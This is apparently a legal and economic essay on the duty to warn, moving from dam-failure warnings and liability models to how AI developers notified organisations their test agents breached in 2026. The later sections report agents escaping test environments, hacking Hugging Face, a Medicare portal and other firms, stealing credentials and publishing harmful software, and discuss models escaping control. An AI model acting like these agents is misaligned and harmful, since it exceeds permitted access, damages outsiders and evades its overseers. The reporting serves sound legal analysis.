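The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates many American hydroelectric dams, asks owners to calculate in advance whether a warning could arrive in time. The *Time Sensitive EAP Initiative* reports that FERC wrote to them in September 2009 about the timing of their emergency action plans (EAPs). In the example in FERC's *Method for Assessing Time-Sensitive EAPs* (2020), a flood would reach the nearest house 30 minutes after a sudden dam failure. The company would take 14 minutes to detect the failure, 23 to confirm it and 8 to tell the authorities, who would need another 20 to warn or evacuate the nearest two houses. The total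 is 65 minutes, 35 more than the flood would take to reach the nearest house.

In the example, cameras, more sensitive alarms and shorter chains of calls would reduce the company's share from 45 minutes to 20, but the total would still be 10 minutes too long. The company and the authorities make up those 10 minutes by agreeing to telephone both houses directly and by giving the residents evacuation instructions every year. FERC accepts that there may never be enough time for houses directly below some dams.

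An owner who calculated years ago that he could not warn the people below his dam in time cannot treat the lack of time as mere bad luck. The useful precaution in that case is to keep the reservoir lower or strengthen the dam before an emergency begins.

### Whether futility makes the duty stricter

The argument for a more demanding duty starts with section 39, which requires reasonable care "to prevent or minimize the harm" and does not say that a warning is enough. Minnesota's court said the two drivers could either remove the danger or give adequate warning. If the same choice applies to anyone who creates a danger, and no warning could be adequate, the creator must consider removing it. Product law also supports this argument. *When Is Misuse Reasonably Foreseeable?*, in *In Compliance Magazine*, summarises the accepted order as designing out a hazard, then guarding against it, and warning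 only as a last resort.

The law on visitors to land also offers some support. Under section 343A of the Second Restatement, which a dissenting judge quoted in the Texas Supreme Court (2010), a landowner is not normally liable to his invited visitors for an obvious danger, but he can be if he should expect them to be harmed despite knowing about it. The residents of the valley are in much the same position as someone who knows about a danger but cannot avoid it.

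Under the Hand formula, the same standard of care demands more of the owner when a warning cannot help. Suppose that, before any fault appeared, the dam had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each year. If sirens and a good evacuation plan would save nine in ten of the 2,400 residents, a failure would kill 240. The expected loss would be 0.24 deaths a year, or $2.4 million at $10 million a life. If no warning could arrive in time, all 2,400 would die, and the expected loss would be $24 million a year. Keeping the reservoir low enough to remove the risk might cost $5 million a year in lost electricity. The owner could reasonably decline to spend that money in the first case but not in the second.

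Defendants can reply with the old maxim that the law does not compel anyone to do a useless act. They are right that a court should not award damages for failure to give a warning that would have saved nobody. But the maxim covers only useless acts, so it does not excuse an owner who could have lowered the water. A claimant in the valley would do better to sue over the reservoir than over the owner's failure to warn in the last ten minutes.

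A person who created a danger has an interest in believing that a warning would be useless, because warning people may be embarrassing or expensive. Courts should therefore ask him for evidence that it would have been useless, which the majority in *Thompson* did not do. In *Coates* the rangers assumed that a meadow would absorb the water, and the judge held that this belief had at some point become unreasonable.

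The maxim applies most strongly where neither a warning nor any other precaution would help. Suppose someone blamelessly starts a fire that nobody can put out, and the people in its path cannot escape. If he has done everything that could reasonably help, he is not liable under section 39. If he had instead started the fire carelessly, his victims could sue him for that without having to prove that a warning would have saved them. He may also face strict liability if a court classes the activity as abnormally dangerous.

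## The economics of who should warn

Economists who study accidents usually care less about who created a danger than about who can deal with it at the lowest cost. They want to minimise the combined total of harm from accidents and spending on prevention. On this view, courts should put the duty to warn on the party that can most cheaply learn of a danger and reduce it. The American law professor Guido Calabresi called that party the cheapest cost avoider.

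The person who created the danger is often the cheapest cost avoider. The truck crews in *Montgomery* already knew that the road was blocked, and one of them only had to walk up the hill with a flare. Without a warning, every driver would have had to stop before every icy crest in case a truck blocked the road beyond it.

Sometimes one party knows about a hazard and another can most easily guard against it. A worker's wife could have washed his clothes more safely if she had known about the asbestos on them, but she had no practical way to find out, whereas the firm knew much more. A warning is most useful in this situation, because it gives the information to the person who can use it.

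Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, proposed that the party best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the comparison, should bear the loss. A court would decide only who should make the comparison, whereas under the Hand formula it must calculate for itself whether a precaution was worth taking. The chosen party would then have its own money at stake. An asbestos firm that had to pay when workers' wives fell ill from washing work clothes would have a good reason to tell them how to wash the clothes safely.

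The cheapest cost avoider may be a bystander. The police could have rung Esengul Woodcock with almost no effort, although they had not made her former partner dangerous. Applied alone, Calabresi's idea would impose duties to warn on many people whom the common law allows to keep quiet.

### Why bystanders are different

Landes and Posner (1978), in *Salvors, Finders, Good Samaritans, and Other Rescuers*, gave economic reasons why the law might not compel a bystander to rescue anyone. One is that a strong swimmer might avoid the beach for fear of having to save someone. His presence makes the beach safer for everyone else, and nobody pays him for it. A duty to rescue works like a tax on that presence, so it might leave fewer rescuers within reach.

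Landes and Posner also pointed out that people already perform many rescues out of altruism, at no cost to the courts. Rescuers value the recognition they receive. If rescue were compulsory, onlookers could not tell a generous rescuer from one who feared a lawsuit, and rescuers would lose some of that recognition.

These reasons are much weaker for the person who created the hazard. A duty to warn makes strangers less safe if it keeps a strong swimmer off the beach, but safer if it discourages someone from creating hazards. His activity may be valuable, but he normally earns something from it and can weigh those earnings against the cost of a warning. Altruism is also less reliable in his case, because a warning may reveal what he did. Gemma Evans was afraid of getting into trouble, so she did not call an ambulance for her half-sister. People also give little credit to someone who warns them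 of a hazard he created himself.

Rewards for warning would not work well for someone who creates a hazard. Maritime law entitles a salvor, someone who saves a ship or its cargo from danger, to an award for what he saves. A similar payment might encourage bystanders to give warnings, but a person who could collect it for warning about his own hazards would have a reason to create more of them.

However, Landes and Posner's first reason is stronger again when someone contributed very little to the danger. If Bill owed Mike a duty merely for inviting him to a basketball game, the law would burden invitations, which are useful and rarely hurt anyone. The characteristic-risk limit in section 39 avoids much of this problem.

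### When a warning is worth its cost

A warning costs money to give, and the people who act on it also bear costs. It is worthwhile if

W + V < P × L × s

where W is the cost of giving the warning, V is the cost of the victims' precautions, P and L are the probability and the loss, as in the Hand formula, and s is the share of the loss that the warning would avoid.

Suppose a firm's storage tank has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a leak that would do $100 million of damage to the neighbourhood, an expected loss of $100,000. The firm could warn the neighbours for $20,000, and they would then spend $10,000 on precautions that would halve the damage. The warning is worthwhile because it would avoid $50,000 of expected loss at a total cost of $30,000. If the precautions would avoid only a quarter of the damage, the benefit would fall to $25,000, which is less than the cost.

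Now suppose the firm could make the tank completely safe for $25,000. The table compares its options before anyone pays damages.

| Choice | Cost to the firm | Expected cost to the neighbours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Warn | $20,000 | $60,000 | $80,000 |
| Repair the tank | $25,000 | $0 | $25,000 |

Repairing the tank is better, even though it costs the firm $5,000 more than a warning. The repair would still be better at any price below $80,000.

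If a court treats a warning as sufficient, though, the firm will save $5,000 by warning, and the neighbours will be $60,000 worse off than if it had repaired the tank. If the firm has to pay for any damage, whether or not it warned, warning will cost it $70,000 on average and it will choose the repair. A duty to take reasonable care can produce the same result if the court asks whether the firm should have repaired the tank as well as whether it warned.

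Too many warnings can also do harm. Suppose a notice about a minor hazard would cost $100 and avoid $1,000 of expected loss, but would distract one in twenty of the people who would otherwise have acted on the warning about the tank. That distraction would add about $2,500 to the expected loss from a leak, so the neighbourhood would be safer without the notice. If another firm issued the notice, it would have little reason to care about this effect, and its lawyers might want the notice as protection against a claim.

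The Third Restatement's drafters suggested limiting the duty to warn about products where a warning would cause "information overload", or where only a small percentage of customers were at risk. Rheingold and Feinglass objected that the social cost of overload is hard to measure, and that juries can apply the traditional duty well enough. They are right that the cost is hard to measure, but it could still be large. The danger of overload is probably greatest for products with long lists of side effects. People who live near a factory rarely receive so many notices about it that they stop reading them.

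### Why strangers cannot bargain

A customer has some protection even without a legal duty to warn, because she can refuse to buy. In the model in Polinsky and Shavell's *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012), she buys a product only if it is worth at least its price plus the harm she expects from it. If she learns that the product is dangerous, the firm must cut its price or lose the sale. This protection is imperfect because consumers may underestimate the risk, as Geistfeld notes in *Products Liability* (1997).

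A stranger cannot make the firm cut its price, because she isn't buying anything. The tank's neighbours would gain by paying the firm anything up to $100,000 to repair it, and the firm would gain by accepting anything above $25,000, but the neighbours don't know that the tank is dangerous, and they can't judge what that information is worth until they have it. If there are 10,000 households, $2.50 from each would cover the repair, but each would be better off letting the others pay. Some future victims may not live there yet. The developers in the Hoechst Celanese case bought their land years after the chemicals had spilled.

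Strangers cannot bargain for protection, which is an economic reason to protect them at least as strongly as customers. The common law developed in nearly the opposite order, because courts found it easier to recognise duties between people who already dealt with each other. An economist would see the lack of a relationship in *Holdampf* as the reason the worker's wife needed the law's help.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, similarly distinguishes product accidents, where market forces add to the pressure of liability, from catastrophic accidents that do not involve products, where market forces provide too little discipline.

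### Whether a duty to warn makes firms avoid finding out

A firm that must reveal what it learns about a danger may prefer not to learn it. Polinsky and Shavell modeled this problem by assuming that each firm sells a different product and can pay to discover how harmful it is, at a cost that varies by firm. If disclosure is voluntary, firms publish good news and hide bad news. Customers become suspicious of a firm that says nothing, but they cannot tell whether it is hiding bad news or never investigated. Firms with bad news therefore benefit from being grouped with firms that never investigated.

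A duty to disclose lets customers make better use of what firms know, but it also leads fewer firms to investigate their products, because they would lose sales by disclosing bad news. Some firms investigate only if they may keep bad results to themselves. When such a firm finds that its product is safer than expected and announces this, some people buy a product they would wrongly have avoided. Polinsky and Shavell show that this gain can, but need not, outweigh the harm from hidden bad news, and they found no simple condition for when it does.

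They accept that mandatory disclosure would be better if the government could also make firms do the right amount of research, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do this. American rules, for example, require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one.

Shavell's earlier paper, *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), was more favourable to disclosure duties. It concluded that it is desirable to require sellers to disclose what they know about the value of what they sell, and that only buyers might need the freedom to keep silent. A firm with a hazard is more like a seller, because it already has the dangerous thing and is deciding what to tell others about it.

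The case for voluntary disclosure is weaker still when the people in danger are strangers. A firm investigates its product partly because good news will attract customers. It would gain much less from telling the neighbours that its tank is sound, since they buy nothing from it. Letting the firm keep bad news secret would therefore do little to encourage it to inspect the tank.

But a duty that applies only to firms that already know of a danger can still discourage inspections. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that the tank has the dangerous fault, and an inspection costs $5,000. If the firm must warn only when it knows of the fault, inspecting will cost it $7,000 on average, which is the $5,000 plus a 1 in 10 chance of spending $20,000 on a warning. It can avoid that cost by not inspecting. If it must pay for any damage whether or not it knew, not inspecting will cost it $10,000 on average,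 while inspecting and repairing any fault will cost $7,500, so it will inspect.

Shavell had studied the general problem in his 1992 article *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*. According to Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, he found that strict liability leads people both to investigate and to take care to the right extent. He also found that the results under negligence depend on the details of the rule, such as whether courts consider the decision not to investigate or only the level of care. In another 1992 article, Louis Kaplow and Shavell argued that negligence can encourage too much investigation, because a person who meets the standard of care does not pay for the accidents that still happen.

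An owner has much less to gain by staying ignorant under a "should know" standard than under a "reason to know" standard, because "should know" lets a court ask whether a careful owner would have spent $5,000 on an inspection.

Insurance can make ignorance more attractive. An owner who does not know how dangerous his tank is can buy cover at an average price, but if he inspects it, he may learn that he faces much higher costs. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that a cautious owner may therefore prefer not to know, even if the inspection is free. The effect is probably smaller for large companies, which can usually absorb such costs more easily. Bajtelsmit and Thistle also acknowledge that insurers can raise premiums after a loss.

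Strict liability can also distort testing when nobody could have known about a danger before it hurt someone. Lee finds in *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk* that a seller may secretly test too much, so that it can withdraw or repair a harmful product before the public notices, or test too little, for fear that a whistle-blower will leak a bad result. A secret repair protects future users, but people already exposed still need a warning because they might benefit from treatment.

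### Firms that cannot pay

The threat of damages works only if the firm has enough to lose. Economists call a firm judgment-proof if its assets cannot cover the harm it might cause. If the owner of the tank has only $10 million, a $100 million leak will cost it at most $10 million. Its own expected loss is $10,000, so it has no financial reason to spend $25,000 on a repair or $20,000 on a warning, although either would be worthwhile for society.

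Judgment-proof firms have especially little reason to warn. Suppose the owner has $30 million and cannot repair the tank. A warning would reduce the damage from $100 million to $50 million, but under strict liability the firm would gain nothing by warning, since an accident would take all its assets either way. A negligence rule works better if a warning is all that reasonable care requires. The firm can then escape liability by spending $20,000 on a warning, which it will do to avoid an expected loss of $30,000. If it had only $10 million, it would stay silent under either rule.

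A firm can also avoid paying because nobody sues. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* treats this, along with the inability to pay, as a weakness of liability. Failing to warn makes a suit less likely, since people who never hear about a danger may not know who made them ill. If a slow leak caused $100,000 of expected harm but victims could trace only a fifth of it to the firm, the firm would expect to pay $20,000, which is less than the cost of the repair.

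Shavell concluded that governments should generally combine liability with safety regulation. Regulators can require a repair before anyone gets hurt, but they know less about the risks than firms do. The threat of damages gives firms a reason to deal with dangers regulators have missed.

Compulsory insurance is another possible answer. An insurer that can afford to pay claims has a reason to prevent accidents, and it can set premiums according to risk, monitor the firm or refuse cover. But insurance also makes the firm less careful, because someone else will pay. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, argues that the benefits can outweigh this problem for rare disasters, and applies this argument to frontier AI developers. He also notes that critics have found insurers encouraging customers to hide information to avoid liability. An insurer saves money when a warning prevents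 an injury, but once people have been exposed, it may save more if they never find out what made them ill.

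## AI agents that breached outside organisations, and when the victims were told

In 2026 several frontier developers, the firms that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, discovered that AI agents they were testing had broken into the computers of outside organisations. Agents are AI models that carry out tasks by themselves with tools such as a web browser. The developers had not intended to attack anyone real, and some of the organisations had noticed nothing. The organisations needed to know about the breaches, and the developers had to decide when to tell them.

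### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. In July OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, including a prototype it never planned to release. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and ran the tests in an environment it believed was isolated from the internet.

According to OpenAI's technical report, agents got onto the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They obtained some internal data, four private code repositories and credentials for its live systems. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed to be connected with the tests (IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*). The agents also used four accounts on four other services. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said it was notifying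 the owners of such services directly.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. It announced the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack. That day OpenAI told Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible, and it told the public on 21 July.

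OpenAI therefore passed on what it knew almost at once, about ten days after the intrusion began. Its delay in finding out is harder to defend. Around 26 May, one of its teams had seen an agent using an unapproved message board and had also seen cases of unauthorised internet access. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to the same kind of hacking test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, staff found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of an internal software store. OpenAI took the store offline and tightened its controls, then resumed the hacking tests on 7 July. It has since accepted that "some early signals" could have prompted an earlier response.

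The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis of the Hugging Face breach on 26 August. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their analysis therefore could not determine whether OpenAI should have acted on the earlier signals, or how well it treated Hugging Face afterwards.

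### The Australian Medicare portal

The Medicare case involved a much longer delay. Services Australia, the government agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, publishes Medicare statistics through an online portal. On 18 June (early on 19 June in eastern Australia), an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine got into the portal's server after the site had refused some of its requests. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" and said that the agent had accessed only public information on three other government sites.

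OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, while reviewing past tests and training runs after the Hugging Face incident. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September. Documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* show that the email went to an address for public tip-offs about security and nobody read it for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September.

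The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and had used the wrong channel. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from the breach to the email, but OpenAI did not know about the breach for most of that time. The four weeks it took to send the email after finding out are more damaging. The complaint about the channel is partly fair, although the agency had set up that address to receive reports of security weaknesses and checked it only once a day.

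### Anthropic, Google and Meta

After OpenAI's announcement in July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three breaches, the earliest from April. All three happened in tests provided by Irregular, an Israeli company that checks the security of AI systems. Anthropic had told the models that everything was simulated and that they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the models did have access.

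In the most serious case, Claude obtained an organisation's credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another, it published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems during the roughly one hour it was available. One system belonged to a security company, whose credentials Claude took and used to go further into its network. In the third, it broke into a company's internet-facing application.

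Anthropic began its review on Thursday 23 July, had found all three breaches by Friday, and sent notices on Monday. When it published its account on 30 July, it had reached two of the organisations and was still trying to contact the third. Neither of the two had noticed anything. Anthropic later reported a fourth incident.

Google's Gemini model got into three companies' systems in May, also during tests by Irregular, which told Google in late July. Google says that Gemini stopped in each case and that Google made sure the three companies knew, but its statement gave no date for when they were told. The public learned of the breaches in September, when the Wall Street Journal reported them. Google had seen no need to announce them because the model had not damaged the companies, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

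*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a Meta model also got into a real outside service. Irregular told Meta in late July too, but it is not clear when the service's owner found out. Meta said its model had not escaped from a secure environment or carried out an advanced cyberattack (ETV Bharat, *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test*, 2026).

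Irregular regards the breaches in its tests at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as a single problem. Some reports also link Irregular to the Hugging Face breach, but OpenAI's account places that breach in OpenAI's internal test environment.

### OpenAI's reasons for waiting

OpenAI attributed the four weeks before it emailed Services Australia to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave the same reason to an Australian parliamentary committee on 6 October. But he said that OpenAI should have told the people affected much sooner, and that it is better to inform them "even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

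Kwon was right to concede this. A firm has good reason to check before telling someone they have been hacked, because a false alarm could make them shut down a service needlessly. But OpenAI could have told the agency what it had found and sent the details later. Anthropic's notices took three days, including a weekend. OpenAI was reviewing far more material, from billions of runs, and has now notified more than 100 organisations around the world. The amount of material might excuse OpenAI for finding the breach late, but it does not explain why the company waited after its security team had written the breach down.

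Google's reason, that nothing was damaged, is an argument about whether to tell the public. A duty based on creating a danger would require Google to tell the three companies, which it says it did, but not necessarily anyone else. OpenAI has since published a framework for reporting its agents' misbehaviour. Cases that affect outsiders go on a "Slow Track", although OpenAI says it intends to publish a first notice as soon as possible.

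### Whether the developers created the danger

If one of the breached organisations sued a developer for not telling it about the breach, it could argue that the developer had created the danger by running the agents. Under the continuing-risk rule, the organisation would not have to prove that the developer had been careless in running them.

The rule does not require the defendant to be the only cause, so it would not help the developers to reply that others had contributed. Some account holders had left their credentials exposed on the internet, and Hugging Face's software had flaws. In the Irregular tests, neither company knew that the machines were online. Blaming the agent would not help a developer either, because the victim could not sue the agent instead. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), a nonprofit that has sued OpenAI, says that "OpenAI is responsible for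 the conduct of its agents" (Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

The harm must also be characteristic of the conduct. Breaking into computers is an obvious risk of testing how well an agent can do that, but a less obvious risk of asking one to look up health statistics, as OpenAI did in the Medicare case. OpenAI would presumably call that task ordinary research. The agency would say that OpenAI had sent out an agent without the usual safeguards, about three weeks after one of its teams had seen other agents reach the internet without permission. The agency's description seems better, but a judge could reasonably choose either.

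### Whether the danger continued

Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion before OpenAI knew about it. The stolen credentials remained a danger until Hugging Face replaced them, but it had already begun to do so, and by 20 July a warning could have prevented little. Hugging Face would have a better complaint that OpenAI carelessly resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, two days after finding that its own systems were compromised. Reasonable care might then have required OpenAI to keep the tests off, which would have protected Hugging Face even though nobody at OpenAI knew that it would be the target.

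In the Medicare case the danger lasted longer, but OpenAI could say that it had not created all of it. The weakness in the portal existed before its agent arrived, and OpenAI found no sign that the agent still had access. However, the agent had entered the system and left a file on the server, so OpenAI was more than a bystander. The agency could not know whether its system was safe until it learned of the intrusion. A court could treat that uncertainty as a continuing result of the intrusion, though it might be less willing to hold OpenAI responsible for the risk that somebody else would use the same weakness.

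Anthropic's case is the clearest, because its models had copied passwords or other credentials from two organisations that did not know they needed to change them. The organisations remained in danger until someone told them.

### Whether a notice would have reached them and helped

The victim in *Thompson* was one unnamed child among many. That difficulty hardly arises here, because a developer that had gone through its records could usually tell whose systems its agents had entered. Anthropic's failure to reach the third organisation by 30 July would breach the duty only if it had not tried hard enough. The 15 systems that ran its harmful software are a harder case, because Anthropic had not chosen them and might not know who owned them all. It gave technical details to the operators of the public software library where Claude had published the package. A court might accept that as reasonable,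 much as asbestos suppliers could meet their duty by warning the employer.

A notice would also have been useful. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. Services Australia closed the portal five days after the email arrived, so if OpenAI had written on 12 August, the portal might have closed around 17 August. But the agency would have to show that the extra month harmed it. If nobody else used the weakness in that time, a court could find that OpenAI should have written sooner and still award nothing.

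### The kind of harm

The main obstacle is that section 39 covers only physical harm to people or property. The breached organisations mostly lost control of data, had the security of their systems compromised, and spent staff time on repairs. Courts are also reluctant to compensate purely financial losses in negligence. An organisation could argue that an altered computer is damaged property, but the agents mostly copied information or added files, and most of the machines kept working.

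The result would be different if an agent had disabled a hospital's equipment and a patient had died. A developer that learns its agents are loose on the internet may therefore have a duty to warn under section 39, if it has reason to know that they could reach systems on which people's lives depend. That duty would not help a claimant that had lost only data. This limit is awkward because the developer may not know until afterwards which kind of system its agents have entered, but it follows from the rule's wording.

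Breach-notification statutes typically require the organisation that holds personal information to tell the people concerned, but do not require an intruder to tell the organisation. Australia's statute allows 30 days to assess a suspected breach. Services Australia took 50 days or more to notify the regulator of 117 of its 165 breaches, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. The Australian government is considering compulsory reporting of cybersecurity incidents involving AI, which OpenAI told the committee it would welcome.

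### Lawsuits and investigations

The suits so far rely on other laws. On 29 September LASST sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's anti-hacking statute and its Unfair Competition Law. It seeks a court order to stop OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission. The suit is weakest on LASST's own loss, because the agents did not enter LASST's systems. LASST says it had to divert resources to educating regulators and the public (Mint's *OpenAI sued after 700-agent AI swarm hacked Hugging Face*). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Hugging Face has not joined it, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*, and its chief executive has said he sees no malicious intent on OpenAI's part.

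Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party. His request also covers "failing to warn", but The National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* shows that he means warnings about ChatGPT itself. Those warnings would protect ChatGPT's users but would not help an agency whose server an agent had entered. In Australia, a government taskforce is considering whether OpenAI committed a criminal offence.

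California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)). He relies on the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, which in California means something that affects a community or a considerable number of people. Public nuisance may suit these incidents better than negligence, because the state is asking for an order to end a dangerous practice and does not need to show that OpenAI owed a duty to a particular victim. The state still has to persuade the court that the risk to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the value of the tests. Bonta also wants civil penalties and any profits OpenAI made from the alleged misconduct.

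His complaint also covers incidents involving RubyGems, a library of computer code, and the Wikimedia Foundation. It alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times but had made only 27 of those cases public. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the higher figure counts OpenAI's own reports of lost control, not confirmed attacks. OpenAI can notify an organisation without publishing anything, so the gap does not prove that it left victims uninformed. But Bonta says the company has not answered his office's detailed questions, so outsiders cannot easily check.

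OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). The complaint says that on 20 September, after that work had begun, an agent got out of its test environment during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before anyone stopped it. No court has yet decided whether any of this broke the law.

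## Whether building a frontier model creates a duty to warn everyone

When an AI agent breaks into a server, its developer can usually identify the server's owner and write to them. But some of the dangers people attribute to frontier models threaten nobody in particular. A terrorist might use a model to make a biological weapon, or a model might escape its developer's control. If whoever creates a hazard must warn the people it threatens, the developer would have to warn everyone.

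A claim that developers must warn everyone would be new, and it would probably have to rest on negligence. According to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. Courts have not settled whether a model counts as a product, and even if it does, product law would not cover a model that a firm uses only internally or one that thieves copy. An earlier RAND guide by Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, covers large-scale harm caused by models themselves and by people using them.

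### Building, using and releasing a model

Releasing a model fits the continuing-risk rule most easily. A developer that gives the public a model with exceptional hacking ability leaves other people in more danger than before, which is how Stapleton defines creating a risk. The developer's best reply is that it only supplied a tool, like the gun makers who owed no duty in *Hamilton v. Beretta*. But a developer that runs a model on its own computers receives every request and can refuse it, while the gun makers could not stop a particular shooter.

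Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, draw a similar conclusion from nuclear law. They think AI companies should remain responsible when somebody misuses their systems, just as the operator of a nuclear plant remains liable for harm that third parties cause if it did not take adequate security measures.

Developers also use their most powerful models internally, mainly to speed up AI research. Kierans and colleagues warn that a firm might do this for long periods, giving a model wide permissions without regulators knowing. The firm's claim that it has exposed nobody outside to the model is hard to accept after the attack on Hugging Face, in which one of the models involved was a prototype that OpenAI never planned to release.

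It is harder to argue that merely building a model creates a duty to warn. Kierans and colleagues argue that the risk begins during development, because a model may escape, be stolen, or learn during training to deceive its overseers. But a court could compare the finished model to the gun that Stapleton's shopkeeper locked in a box. The shopkeeper has to keep the gun secure, but nobody expects him to tell the town that he owns one. By that analogy, a duty to warn would begin only when the developer had reason to think its security had failed or might fail.

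A developer might also blame the model. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) explain in *Operational Agency* that when a system makes its own plans, it is harder to show what its developer could foresee and how the developer's choices led to the harm. They suggest that courts look at the system's goals, predictions and safety design for evidence of human fault. A California statute that Ramakrishnan cites bars defendants in civil cases from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence.

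### Whether catastrophe is a characteristic risk

Section 39 covers only the types of risk characteristic of the defendant's conduct. A developer could argue that a general-purpose model has no characteristic risk, because it may write software, answer customers' questions and help scientists. If a court describes the conduct as selling a research assistant, a pandemic looks as accidental as Mike's fall at the basketball game.

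The best argument against calling these dangers a coincidence is that firms routinely test for them. Ramakrishnan notes that most of the evaluations developers have published concern catastrophic risks, especially from cyberattacks, biological weapons and models acting on their own. The EU AI Act also defines systemic risk by what a model can do, whatever its intended use. As Kierans and colleagues explain, it presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations.

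This argument is stronger for some catastrophes than for others. Attacks on the computers of hospitals or power stations are a characteristic risk of a model that is very good at hacking. There is no past example of a model pursuing its own goals and killing everyone, so a judge would have less evidence about whether building models ordinarily threatens this type of harm.

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, would avoid the question by making developers strictly liable. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares frontier development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, which the law treats as abnormally dangerous. A developer would have to pay for the harm however careful it had been, and a warning would not normally excuse it. Ramakrishnan objects that models benefit people who never pay the developer. A developer that bore the full cost of every misuse but got only part of the benefit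 might withhold useful abilities, including ones that help people defend themselves.

### What developers have said about the danger

A developer's silence can be a breach only if the developer has reason to know of the danger, and some developers' statements in 2026 make that easy to prove. In April Anthropic claimed that one of its newest models had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In June it released Claude Fable 5 and said, in a statement that Ramakrishnan quotes, that without safeguards the model's abilities "could be misused to cause serious damage". In the system card for that release, its report on safety tests, Anthropic wrote that a related model, Claude Mythos 5, could without safeguards "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the company's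 threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons.

In August 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI "cannot rule out" that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the level of cyber ability it calls Critical. On 1 September OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that it was treating Astra as its first model at that level. It began releasing the model two days later but restricted the full cyber abilities to a small group. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets these levels. Its April 2025 version covered severe harm, which it defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.

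Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, "is starting to happen across the industry". He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI firms, for the firms to coordinate their pace, and for governments to cooperate.

A developer that can't rule out a danger after testing for it has reason to know of a risk, like the dam owner with the engineer's report. The developer could reply that "cannot rule out" admits ignorance, not danger. That reply would be stronger if a developer used the phrase about every model, but OpenAI used it about one model and one kind of ability.

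### How large the danger is

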